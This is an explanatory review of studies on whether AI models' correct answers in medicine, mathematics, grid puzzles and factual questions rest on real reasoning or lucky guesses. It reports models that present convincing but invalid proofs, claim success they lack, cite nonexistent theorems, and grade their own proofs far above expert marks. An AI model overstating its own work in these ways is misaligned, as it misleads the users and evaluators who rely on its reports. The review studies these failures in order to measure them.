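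Two other recent studies measured how much clinicians agree about models' reasons. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians used labels much like those of Jin and colleagues for explanations of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two medical experts check 202 reasoning steps from 50 radiology cases. The experts found errors in 44 steps. Image reading was still the main weakness, with 77% of those steps involving a misread image.

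| Study | What the clinicians rated | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Image comprehension | 0.47 |
| | Recall of knowledge | 0.56 |
| | Reasoning | 0.70 |
| Hirano and colleagues | Whole response | 0.86 (weighted) |
| Miki and colleagues | Findings in the image | 0.65 (weighted) |
| | Whole response | 0.77 (weighted) |
| *Comparative Diagnostic Performance* | Explanations by GPT-4o | 0.76 (weighted) |
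| | Explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 (weighted) |
| Yao and colleagues | Individual steps | 0.82 |

The agreement values aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and scales differ. But in both studies that rated image descriptions separately, clinicians agreed less about the descriptions than about the reasoning or the whole response. Including the answer probably raises agreement about the whole response, since two radiologists will often agree on whether a diagnosis is right. The high agreement in the study by Yao and colleagues suggests that experts may agree more when they judge one short claim at a time.

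### Keeping the two ratings independent

Physicians who rate both a diagnosis and the reasons for it may not judge the two separately. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude diagnosed 92% correctly and Gemini 86%. Two specialists also judged whether each response had identified the key diagnostic features, and the results were again 92% and 86%. The identical figures could be a coincidence, but the specialists may have credited the features whenever the diagnosis was right, in which case their rating couldn't have revealed a lucky guess.

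Their ratings of the reasoning were more informative. The specialists rated it "good" in 61% of Claude's responses and 40% of Gemini's. Claude had 184 right answers but only 122 responses with good reasoning, so at least 62 of its right answers, or about a third, had reasoning rated only "acceptable" or "poor". The same was true of at least 92 of Gemini's 172 right answers.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion about ten models. Over 3,033 responses, the scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, which goes too far. Easy cases would raise both scores and hard cases would lower both, even if the stated reasoning played no part in the diagnosis. A model that recognises a textbook case can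 also reproduce the textbook argument for it. And a minority of correct diagnoses could still have bad reasons despite a high correlation over all responses.

When raters compare rationales only for correct answers, their preference can't come from one answer being wrong. In *MedGuideX* (2026), physicians compared two models' rationales for 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the medical substance of the rationales from the model trained on clinical guidelines, but found the two models nearly equal in clarity. This shows which model's reasons were better, but not whether either model had sound grounds for its diagnoses.

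### True descriptions that the model guessed

A physician can find every statement in a rationale true and still be misled. Suppose a question mentions a cough and fever, and a model writes that the X-ray shows signs of pneumonia. The model could have inferred this from the symptoms without using the X-ray. If the signs are there, the physician will mark the description as correct. Miki and colleagues warn that some descriptions may be right by chance and receive high ratings, although radiologists can recognise most invented descriptions.

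In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 image-based questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, then removed the image. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 37% to 38% right, compared with 20% for random guessing and 62% to 67% with the image. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. Apparently, it had been guessing from familiar combinations of options. The researchers also read some of the models' explanations and found correct answers that cited features not present in the image, but they don't report how often this happened.

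Ratings alone can't establish that a rationale is faithful. According to *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), researchers need to test faithfulness by changing the relevant evidence or reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4V's explanation for one correct diagnosis. The model had diagnosed a blocked artery in the lung and cited a characteristic sign on the X-ray. When they removed the X-ray, it changed its diagnosis to pneumonia, and they concluded that the explanation was not fictional. The change is good evidence that the answer depended on the X-ray, but not that it depended on the cited sign, because removing the X-ray also removed everything else in the image.

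## Mathematicians deciding whether a correct answer was derived or guessed

Mathematicians can hold an AI system's reasons to a stricter standard than physicians can, because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion, while a well-supported diagnosis can still be wrong. But many tests of mathematical ability require only a final number, which a model can get right without proving anything.

### Right numbers without proofs

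Suppose you mark points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the most regions the lines can make inside it. One point gives one region, two give two, three give four and four give eight. Someone who assumes the number keeps doubling will predict 16 regions for five points, which is correct, and 32 for six, where the maximum is 31. Their answer for five points was a lucky guess because it came from a false rule.

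The research organisation Epoch AI tried to make guessing hard when it built FrontierMath, a set of 350 problems ranging from advanced undergraduate mathematics to early-career research. Each problem has a short final answer, typically an integer or an exact expression. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes this format to ease of grading. Blind guesses rarely succeed. Most of the problems are also private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in advance, although OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to 277 of them.

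A model can still make an educated guess. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how Google's Deep Think solved a variant of a public sample problem that was easier than FrontierMath's usual ones. The solution needed a formula from a 2020 paper, which the model sometimes recalled. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating the answer for small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI designs the real problems to resist this strategy, but notes that models can be quite adept at it.

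A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, led to a plainer kind of lucky guess. A snail has to cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start. Surprisingly, it needs only three attempts to be sure of crossing.

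Deep Think gave that answer in four out of ten tries, but its reasoning was completely wrong. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and claimed that some third attempt must then succeed, without describing that attempt. If the monsters in those columns are diagonally adjacent, the snail may not get through. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI's Grok 4 also reached the right number several times in ten tries with an invalid strategy. Epoch AI counted all ten as wrong, but a test that checked only the number would have marked several correct.

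The problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended, so the model may have memorized the answer, three, and made up an argument for it. But it answered 2022 in four of its other tries, and a model that had memorized the answer wouldn't get it wrong almost half the time.

### Epoch AI's review of reasoning traces

Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, looked for guesses in a model's reasoning. They had 14 mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, a now long-outdated OpenAI model, on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. OpenAI supplied the full traces, which outsiders usually can't see.

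The mathematicians rated the correct answers for "cheesing" on a five-point scale, where 5 meant no cheesing. Ho and colleagues use this slang term for cases where a model essentially guesses an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. More than half of the 13 correct traces got a 5, so if each trace had one rating, at most six involved any cheesing. Ho and colleagues call the traces with cheesing "a substantial minority".

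In one of these cases, the model formed a true conjecture through informal reasoning. The mathematician who read the trace said the model "does not even attempt to prove" it. The model applied the conjecture to the problem and got the right answer, but the problem's author had intended solvers to prove it first.

The definition of cheesing combines guessing with departing from the intended reasoning, but a model can do either without the other. It might prove its answer by a method the author never considered, or follow the author's method but guess at one step. The mathematicians judged whether the model used the intended method, so a low score is only indirect evidence that it didn't know the answer.

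Ho and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement between raters or say whether any trace had two raters. With 14 mathematicians and 29 traces, each person would have read about two if no two read the same one. Mathematicians could easily differ over how much of an argument a model may skip before it counts as cheesing. There were only 13 correct answers, so a different verdict on one would change the rate by almost eight percentage points.

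The rate is also weak evidence of how often the model usually guessed, because OpenAI ran the model on a subset of FrontierMath and Epoch AI didn't have access to all of the traces. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, but they didn't examine whether they do. A model that applies a conjecture without proving it may have learned a closely related theorem in training, and so had better grounds for its answer than its trace shows.

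Other flaws in a trace don't reliably show whether the answer was lucky. About three-quarters of the traces, or roughly 22, contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six correct answers must have come from traces with hallucinations. Some of these errors may have been harmless, like most of those Yeadon and colleagues found behind correct answers in physics.

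Marking only the final answer can also penalise good reasoning. On one problem in partition theory, the model did almost everything right but failed to add up a series of outputs at the end. The problem's author was "so impressed", but the model got no credit because its final answer was wrong, while the unproved conjecture got full credit.

### Whether an unproved conjecture is a guess

People know many things on evidence short of proof, including mathematical evidence. If a model checks a formula against hundreds of varied cases and the formula is true, its answer has real support, and calling it a guess would be harsh. A model that checks only four cases has no more evidence than the person who expected the number of regions in the circle to keep doubling.

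Mathematicians insist on proof because a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. They also use unproved conjectures, but they say when a result depends on one. A model that wrote "assuming this formula always holds" would be making a weaker claim, which its evidence might support. The question in Epoch AI's example required only a number, so the model had little reason to state this assumption.

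One way to settle whether such an answer was lucky is to check how often the model's unproved conjectures are true. This requires looking at wrong answers too, because a false conjecture will usually lead to one. Ho and colleagues give cheesing ratings only for the 13 correct traces. Suppose the model had relied on unproved conjectures in five of these. Its conjectures would look fairly dependable if it had also done so in just one of the 16 wrong traces, but the five successes would look more like luck if it had done so in all 16.

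Instead of labeling these cases "known" or "guessed", raters could also record whether the model proved what it needed, relied on a true but unproved claim, or relied on a false claim. A correct answer that depends on a false claim is a lucky guess. If the claim is true but unproved, whether the answer is a lucky guess depends on the evidence for the claim, which raters could describe separately.

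### Marking proofs out of seven

Competitions that require proofs decide in advance how much an unproved step will cost. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof-based contest for school students. One of the problems asks for every positive whole number k that makes

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

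a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

When n is 2, the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Trying a few more values of n suggests that every even k works. This is the right answer, but the hard part is proving it for all n. A guess would earn full marks if only the answer were checked, but the competition's rules also require the proof, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

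One model, QwQ, by contrast, correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but its later reasoning was confused and it gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a single final answer, which encourage models to give one even when the problem calls for something else.

The four judges had each been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year, and two of them independently marked each solution against a written scheme. For the first problem, which concerns the digits of a large number, the scheme gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it into a usable form, two for showing that the digits are large enough, and one for finishing the argument. A solution lost the final point if it assumed the maximum number of digits without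 proving it.

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Three others scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the remaining seven scored 2.0 or less. The model in Epoch AI's review, o3-mini at its high setting, scored 0.9. That score isn't directly comparable with its 13 correct answers out of 29, because the problems were different and Epoch AI had only some of the traces. But the judges often penalised the same habit the mathematicians had noticed, in which models found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Petrov and colleagues note that this might work when a problem needs only a number, but it doesn't prove anything. They also found that o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

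The published scores are averages of the two judges' marks, so they don't show how closely the judges agreed. An average of 3.5 could come from marks of three and four, or of zero and seven. The judges also saw five models' solutions, including those of the four highest scorers, without full anonymity. This could have affected their marks, though probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

A marking scheme also depends on a competent marker. Petrov and colleagues gave the same schemes to language models, along with a correct solution to each problem. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points instead of 0.9, and Claude 3.7 gave them 17.1. Both models often awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning.

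The models' own claims didn't help either. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved it. The only exceptions the researchers highlight are two attempts by o3 at one problem. Epoch AI hired two mathematicians to try Grok 4. One similarly found that it could produce very convincing but incorrect proofs, and the other remarked that people are often more upfront when they don't have an answer.

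### Referees for research proofs

These results are now old. In 2025, Deep Think set a record by solving 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but models have since done far better. By July 2026, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. They recruited 30 specialists as referees and asked them to give most weight to whether a proof was correct. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it, and editors combined their reports into one verdict.

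| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | 19 |

Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask themselves whether they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. This test is useful for any study of lucky guesses because it separates slips in an otherwise sound argument from gaps that leave the answer unsupported.

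The referees also had to judge claims that were plausible but unproved. In a problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence, a system called ProofCouncil relied on a claim that it attributed to two earlier papers. One proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on ways to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

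No one could prove a complete answer to another problem. If some weights add up to 1 and each is kept with probability p, for which values of p is the total kept weight at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are? The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspect that this holds for every p up to 1/3, but they have proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

ProofCouncil settled the question only for certain values of p, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and passed with minor revisions. Two other systems claimed a proof for the whole range up to 1/3, and the referees rejected both. They found a counterexample to a claim that one proof relied on. The other proof, by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, relied on a claim slightly stronger than an open conjecture. Both systems may be right about the range, but neither proof justifies the answer.

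Some flaws would be hard for a non-expert to find. One problem was to determine whether a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does, but cited a theorem as if it applied everywhere, when the theorem allows exceptions that have zero probability. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. In a geometry problem, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper that contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the rest of the argument.

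The referees often complained that systems handled routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, missing steps were the planted errors that most readers overlooked, so non-expert raters would probably accept many of these proofs.

A sound proof doesn't show that the system derived it independently. Several solutions to a problem about paper Möbius bands closely followed a published proof of a similar result, even copying its labels, without giving credit. The systems had good grounds for their conclusions, but the argument was adapted from someone else's. ProofCouncil's flawless solution to the problem about the random process used a different approach from that of the problem's contributors. A rater scoring it for cheesing might have marked it down for not using the intended method.

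Abouzaid and colleagues don't report an agreement coefficient, but the editors' summaries describe few disagreements about whether a proof was correct. One referee called a solution "essentially flawless" and another thought it needed minor revisions, but both agreed that it was correct. The referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

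### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. The 166-page proof is meant to show that solutions of the equations can break down after a finite time. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans".

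OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that this doesn't verify the written proof, because an AI system can change an argument while translating it. They illustrate this with the true statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The statement had a valid proof, but not the one they had written.

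Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in Lean requires five and uses a different calculation. Another estimate differs in both statement and proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

If they are right about the code, the result isn't a lucky guess, because the Lean proof provides good grounds for it even if the paper contains a mistake. But a rater judging the written argument must still check the paper.

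*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints containing AI proofs on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held up after revision. Whether any of those conclusions was originally a lucky guess depends on what the repairs involved. If a specialist could have made the correction without anyone needing to check it, the first version already had good grounds for its conclusion. If the repair replaced a central step, the original argument didn't support the conclusion, even though the conclusion was correct.

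## Researchers classifying the rules behind correct puzzle solutions

Epoch AI's "cheesing" ratings combined guessing with departing from the intended reasoning and covered only 13 correct answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether models used the intended method on a much larger set of puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They gave three reasoning models 480 grid puzzles, asked for a written rule with each solution, and labelled the rules by hand.

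### Rules that fit the examples

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a collection built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few examples, each a coloured grid and a transformed version of it, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are 160 sets of examples with three test grids each. An output counts as right only if every cell is right, so a blind guess would almost never succeed.

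A rule can fit the examples by accident and still give the right output. In one puzzle, the solver is meant to pick out the colour in the middle, but a rule about which values are rare happens to pick out the same colour. The researchers used three labels to separate such rules from the ones the designers intended.

| Label | What it means | In the middle-colour puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | The rule fits the examples and captures the intended idea | "Take the colour in the middle" |
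| Correct-unintended | The rule fits the examples but misses the intended idea | The rule about rare values |
| Incorrect | The rule doesn't fit the examples | A rule that gives some other colour |

A rule counts as "correct" here if it fits the examples, even if it produces the wrong output on the test grid. The raters judged whether the model had stated the intended rule, not whether it knew the answer.

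One researcher labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team resolved disagreements through discussion. Two of the researchers, Arseny Moskvichev and Melanie Mitchell, had helped create ConceptARC, so the team was well placed to identify the intended rules.

In a separate test of agreement, four annotators labelled 192 rules. Their raw agreement averaged 84.8% and their kappa averaged 0.70, about the same kappa as Jin and colleagues' two physicians reached on step-by-step reasoning. If each rule has only one right label, that much disagreement means at least about 7.6% of their labels were wrong. The reviewed labels are probably more accurate than a single annotator's, but a difference of a few percentage points between solvers is weak evidence that they differ.

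The main difficulty is probably telling intended rules from unintended ones. Anyone can check whether a rule fits the examples by applying it, but deciding whether a rule about neighbouring cells captures the idea of being inside something takes judgement.

### The rules behind right outputs

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. In the main comparison, they received the grids as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour, and could run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people recruited online drew the output grids and wrote down their rules.

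| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 76% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 60% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 55% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| **People** | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the right outputs. Just over 27% of o3's and Gemini's right outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

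A correct output with an incorrect rule looks most like a lucky guess, because the rule fails even on the examples. But these cases were fairly rare for every solver. Most of the gap between people and either o3 or Gemini comes from unintended rules, which are harder to interpret.

These figures are evidence of luck only if the models used the rules they wrote down. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule accurately described the output that came with it, and for the number grids it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. They take this as evidence that the rules generally reflect the models' reasoning. The evidence is weak, because a rule that matches the output may still not be the one the model used. A model could also solve a puzzle properly but describe its method badly, which would make a sound answer look lucky.

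### Whether an unintended rule is a guess

Some unintended rules do little better than chance. In one puzzle, the only plausible outputs have a cyan line along the top or down the right side. The orientation of the coloured shapes determines which is right, but o3's rule depended on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. The researchers estimate that such a rule would succeed about half the time, and they note that understanding is hard to distinguish from "lucky guessing" by the output alone.

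Other unintended rules work for a reason, but not in every case. One puzzle requires the solver to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. The rule would have given the right output for all three test grids, but it would fail if a thin, open shape lay on top of a solid one.

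A third kind of rule seems close to a valid method. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is a reasonable way to define the outside of a closed shape, and a mathematician might prefer it to a vaguer rule about containers. The rule would fail on a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the container, because the centre cell touches no black and would not be erased. But if the puzzle never includes such squares, it would be harsh to call the answer a lucky guess.

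One way to see how dependable these rules were overall is to count how often each label went with a right output. The study's percentages imply these counts for the number grids:

| Label | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 264 of 275 (96%) | 210 of 221 (95%) | 212 of 276 (77%) |
| Correct-unintended | 76 of 137 (55%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
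| Incorrect | 23 of 65 (35%) | 23 of 147 (16%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

Unintended rules did much better than blind guessing but were far less reliable than intended ones. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, because unintended rules were most common for overlapping shapes, where the models also solved few puzzles. The averages also combine rules like Gemini's, which might nearly always work, with rules like the one about the cyan cell. A rater who wants to identify lucky guesses would have to judge separately whether each unintended rule would work on other grids of the same kind.

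A puzzle's intended rule isn't always the only reasonable one. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) describe a puzzle from a related collection in which the position of a grey cell in a three-by-three grid determines the colour of its row. Two programmers each wrote code to generate more examples. One kept the three-by-three layout, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original examples, though Beger and colleagues argue that a solver would have little reason to infer the second. Nearly all of the intended rules in ConceptARC were discoverable, since at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles.

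### Comparing the models with people

The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct outputs, usually because the person gave no rule or an unclear one. People gave the intended rule for 74% of their correct outputs, which is about the same as o3 and Gemini and less than Claude. They look better than the models only if many of the unclassified rules were also the intended ones.

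If the unclassified rules were like the rest, about 9% of people's right outputs were based on unintended or incorrect rules. If none of them were sound, the figure would be 26%, almost as high as o3's. The figure would match Claude's 19% only if about 60% of the unclassified rules were unsound. That seems unlikely, since many people who solve a puzzle don't bother to explain it well. But people who guessed may have been more likely to leave the explanation blank, so the true figure could be well above 9%.

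People also saw the puzzles as images, while the models in this comparison received them as numbers, which allow shortcuts that colours don't. In one puzzle about "above and below", the solver has to extend an out-of-place colour over the coloured cells above it. In both examples, that colour happened to have the higher number, and o3 based its rule on that coincidence, a mistake that someone looking at red and green squares could not have made.

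A small experiment suggests that models do rely on the numbers. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the collection that inspired ConceptARC, and replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. The researchers think training on such puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits.

Number shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap between o3 and people, though. When o3 received the puzzles as images, 30% of its right outputs still came with unintended or incorrect rules. This comparison isn't perfect, because o3 could use Python to recover numbers from the images. Gemini and Claude solved too few of the image puzzles (28 and 33, respectively) for a useful comparison.

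### Right rules with wrong outputs

When given puzzles as images, the models often stated the intended rule but gave the wrong output. This was true of 28% of o3's wrong outputs, 20% of Gemini's and 11% of Claude's. Beger and colleagues describe this mismatch as a gap between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure.

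| | Numbers: right output | Numbers: intended rule | Images: right output | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 55% | 58% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are of all 480 puzzles and count intended rules whether or not the output was right. If stating the intended rule is a fair measure of competence, accuracy overstated o3's and Gemini's competence with numbers and understated all three models' competence with images.

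Many of the errors with images seem to have come from misreading the grid. The models got its dimensions wrong, placed objects slightly off or confused colours. The researchers found such errors in 49% of o3's responses, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A model can find the right rule and still give a wrong answer because it misreads the test grid, so a study that examined only right answers would miss cases where the model knew the rule.

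Claude had a small gap of this kind even with numbers. In about 4% of the puzzles, its output was right but in the wrong format, for example with brackets around the rows, and the researchers marked it wrong. These errors are failures to follow instructions and don't show whether Claude understood the puzzle.

Competence is harder to measure than performance, however, because writing down a rule is also a performance. A model might apply a rule it can't put into words, or recite a familiar rule it can't use. The written rule and the output are both evidence about the model's competence, but neither is conclusive on its own.

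### Three attempts at the same puzzle

All the results so far come from one attempt at each puzzle. To see how much the attempts varied, the researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, as numbers and without Python, and labelled the rules from every attempt.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs all right or all wrong | 81% | 73% | 52% |
| Same rule label all three times | 54% | 56% | 54% |
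| Average label agreement between two attempts | 68% | 71% | 66% |

The label stayed the same across all three attempts for only about 55% of puzzles. o3's outputs were much more stable than the labels, so on at least about a quarter of the puzzles it was consistently right or consistently wrong while the label changed. Raters who saw different attempts at such a puzzle might disagree about whether o3 had understood it or used a shortcut.

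Some of this variation probably comes from the raters. Annotators agreed on about 85% of labels when they read the same rule, so two attempts could get different labels even if the model's rule hadn't changed. But labels differed about twice as often between two attempts by the same model as between two annotators, which suggests that the models' rules also varied.

A model whose stated rule changes isn't necessarily guessing. A person who can solve an equation in two ways may use either one. If o3 could have produced the intended rule every time but sometimes described a quicker method, it was competent throughout. If it searched for any rule that fitted the examples and stopped at the first one, finding the intended rule was partly luck. Asking the model whether other rules also fit, and which one it would apply to a new grid, might help distinguish these explanations.

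One attempt at each puzzle is still enough to estimate how often a model finds the intended rules overall. Across the three runs, o3 found them 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 55% to 65%. That interval accounts for variation between attempts but not for the choice of these 48 puzzles. The overall rate is little help to a rater deciding whether one answer to a particular puzzle was lucky.

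Testing the same rule on more grids also shows how little one correct output proves. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of puzzles, compared with 63% if it had either fully mastered each rule or failed completely. The actual figure of 23% is between the two, so the model probably had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or badly applied one for many others.

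Stating a rule correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, either. *PotARCin* had newer models write a program for each puzzle's rule and, in separate conversations, apply the rule in other tasks, such as judging whether new pairs of grids followed it. When a model's program was right for the original puzzle but its response to another task was wrong, the program contradicted the response about 79% of the time. So in most of these cases, the model could work out a rule that would have prevented the mistake. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks for 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but for only 146 in both runs.

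## Tests that do without a rater's judgement

When Mondorf and colleagues tested a model on ten grids per puzzle, the pattern of right and wrong outputs was informative even without anyone reading the model's explanations. Other tests also look for guessing in a system's behaviour, using its score, how readily it says "I don't know", or its answers when someone repeats the question.

### Correction for chance

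Suppose a system answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 70 right. If it knew k of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would get about a quarter of its guesses right, so

k + (100 − k) / 4 = 70

and k is 60. The system guessed at the other 40 questions and got 10 of them right by luck.

The wrong answers give the same estimate. Three out of four blind guesses fail, so there is one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. For questions with m options, the general formula is

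known = right − wrong / (m − 1)

This correction for chance estimates a total but doesn't identify any of the guesses. Each of the 70 right answers has the same one-in-seven chance of being a lucky guess. The total is also rough, because a system that guesses blindly at 40 questions could easily get from 5 to 15 right.

A bigger problem is that systems rarely guess blindly. They may be able to rule out some of the options, or they may hold a false belief and not be guessing at all. A score of 70 is consistent with each of these cases:

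| What the system does when it doesn't know | Known answers | Lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a wrong option because of a false belief | 70 | 0 |
| Guesses among all four options | 60 | 10 |
| Rules out one wrong option, then guesses | 55 | 15 |
| Rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 40 | 30 |

The correction can be far off, as the experiment by Gu and colleagues shows. Applying the formula to their results would suggest that the models knew more than a fifth of the answers to medical questions whose images were missing, when the models had apparently been guessing from familiar combinations of options.

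If a question has no answer options to choose from, a blind guess almost never succeeds, so scores need little correction for blind guessing. But an informed guess can still succeed. A system that has narrowed a date down to five possible years will pick the right one about a fifth of the time, and a researcher who sees only the answer can't know that there were five candidates.

### Letting the system decline

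Another approach is to give the system a reason not to guess. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in a 2022 World Cup match (Wout Weghorst). Each response gets one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
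|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and decline the ones it wasn't confident about.

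In SimpleQA, a language model labels the answers, so human judgement was used mostly to write and check the questions. A paid "AI trainer" wrote each question and linked to a page supporting the answer. The question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time, so it might ask "which city" instead of "where". The trainer also checked responses from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers dropped it if the answers differed.

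As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. The researchers examined the mismatches and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One faulty question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it had done in both 2014 and 2015. A model that correctly gave the other year would be marked wrong.

Keeping only questions that some model had got wrong may also make lucky guesses a larger share of those models' remaining correct answers, because it removes many of the questions they would answer correctly every time.

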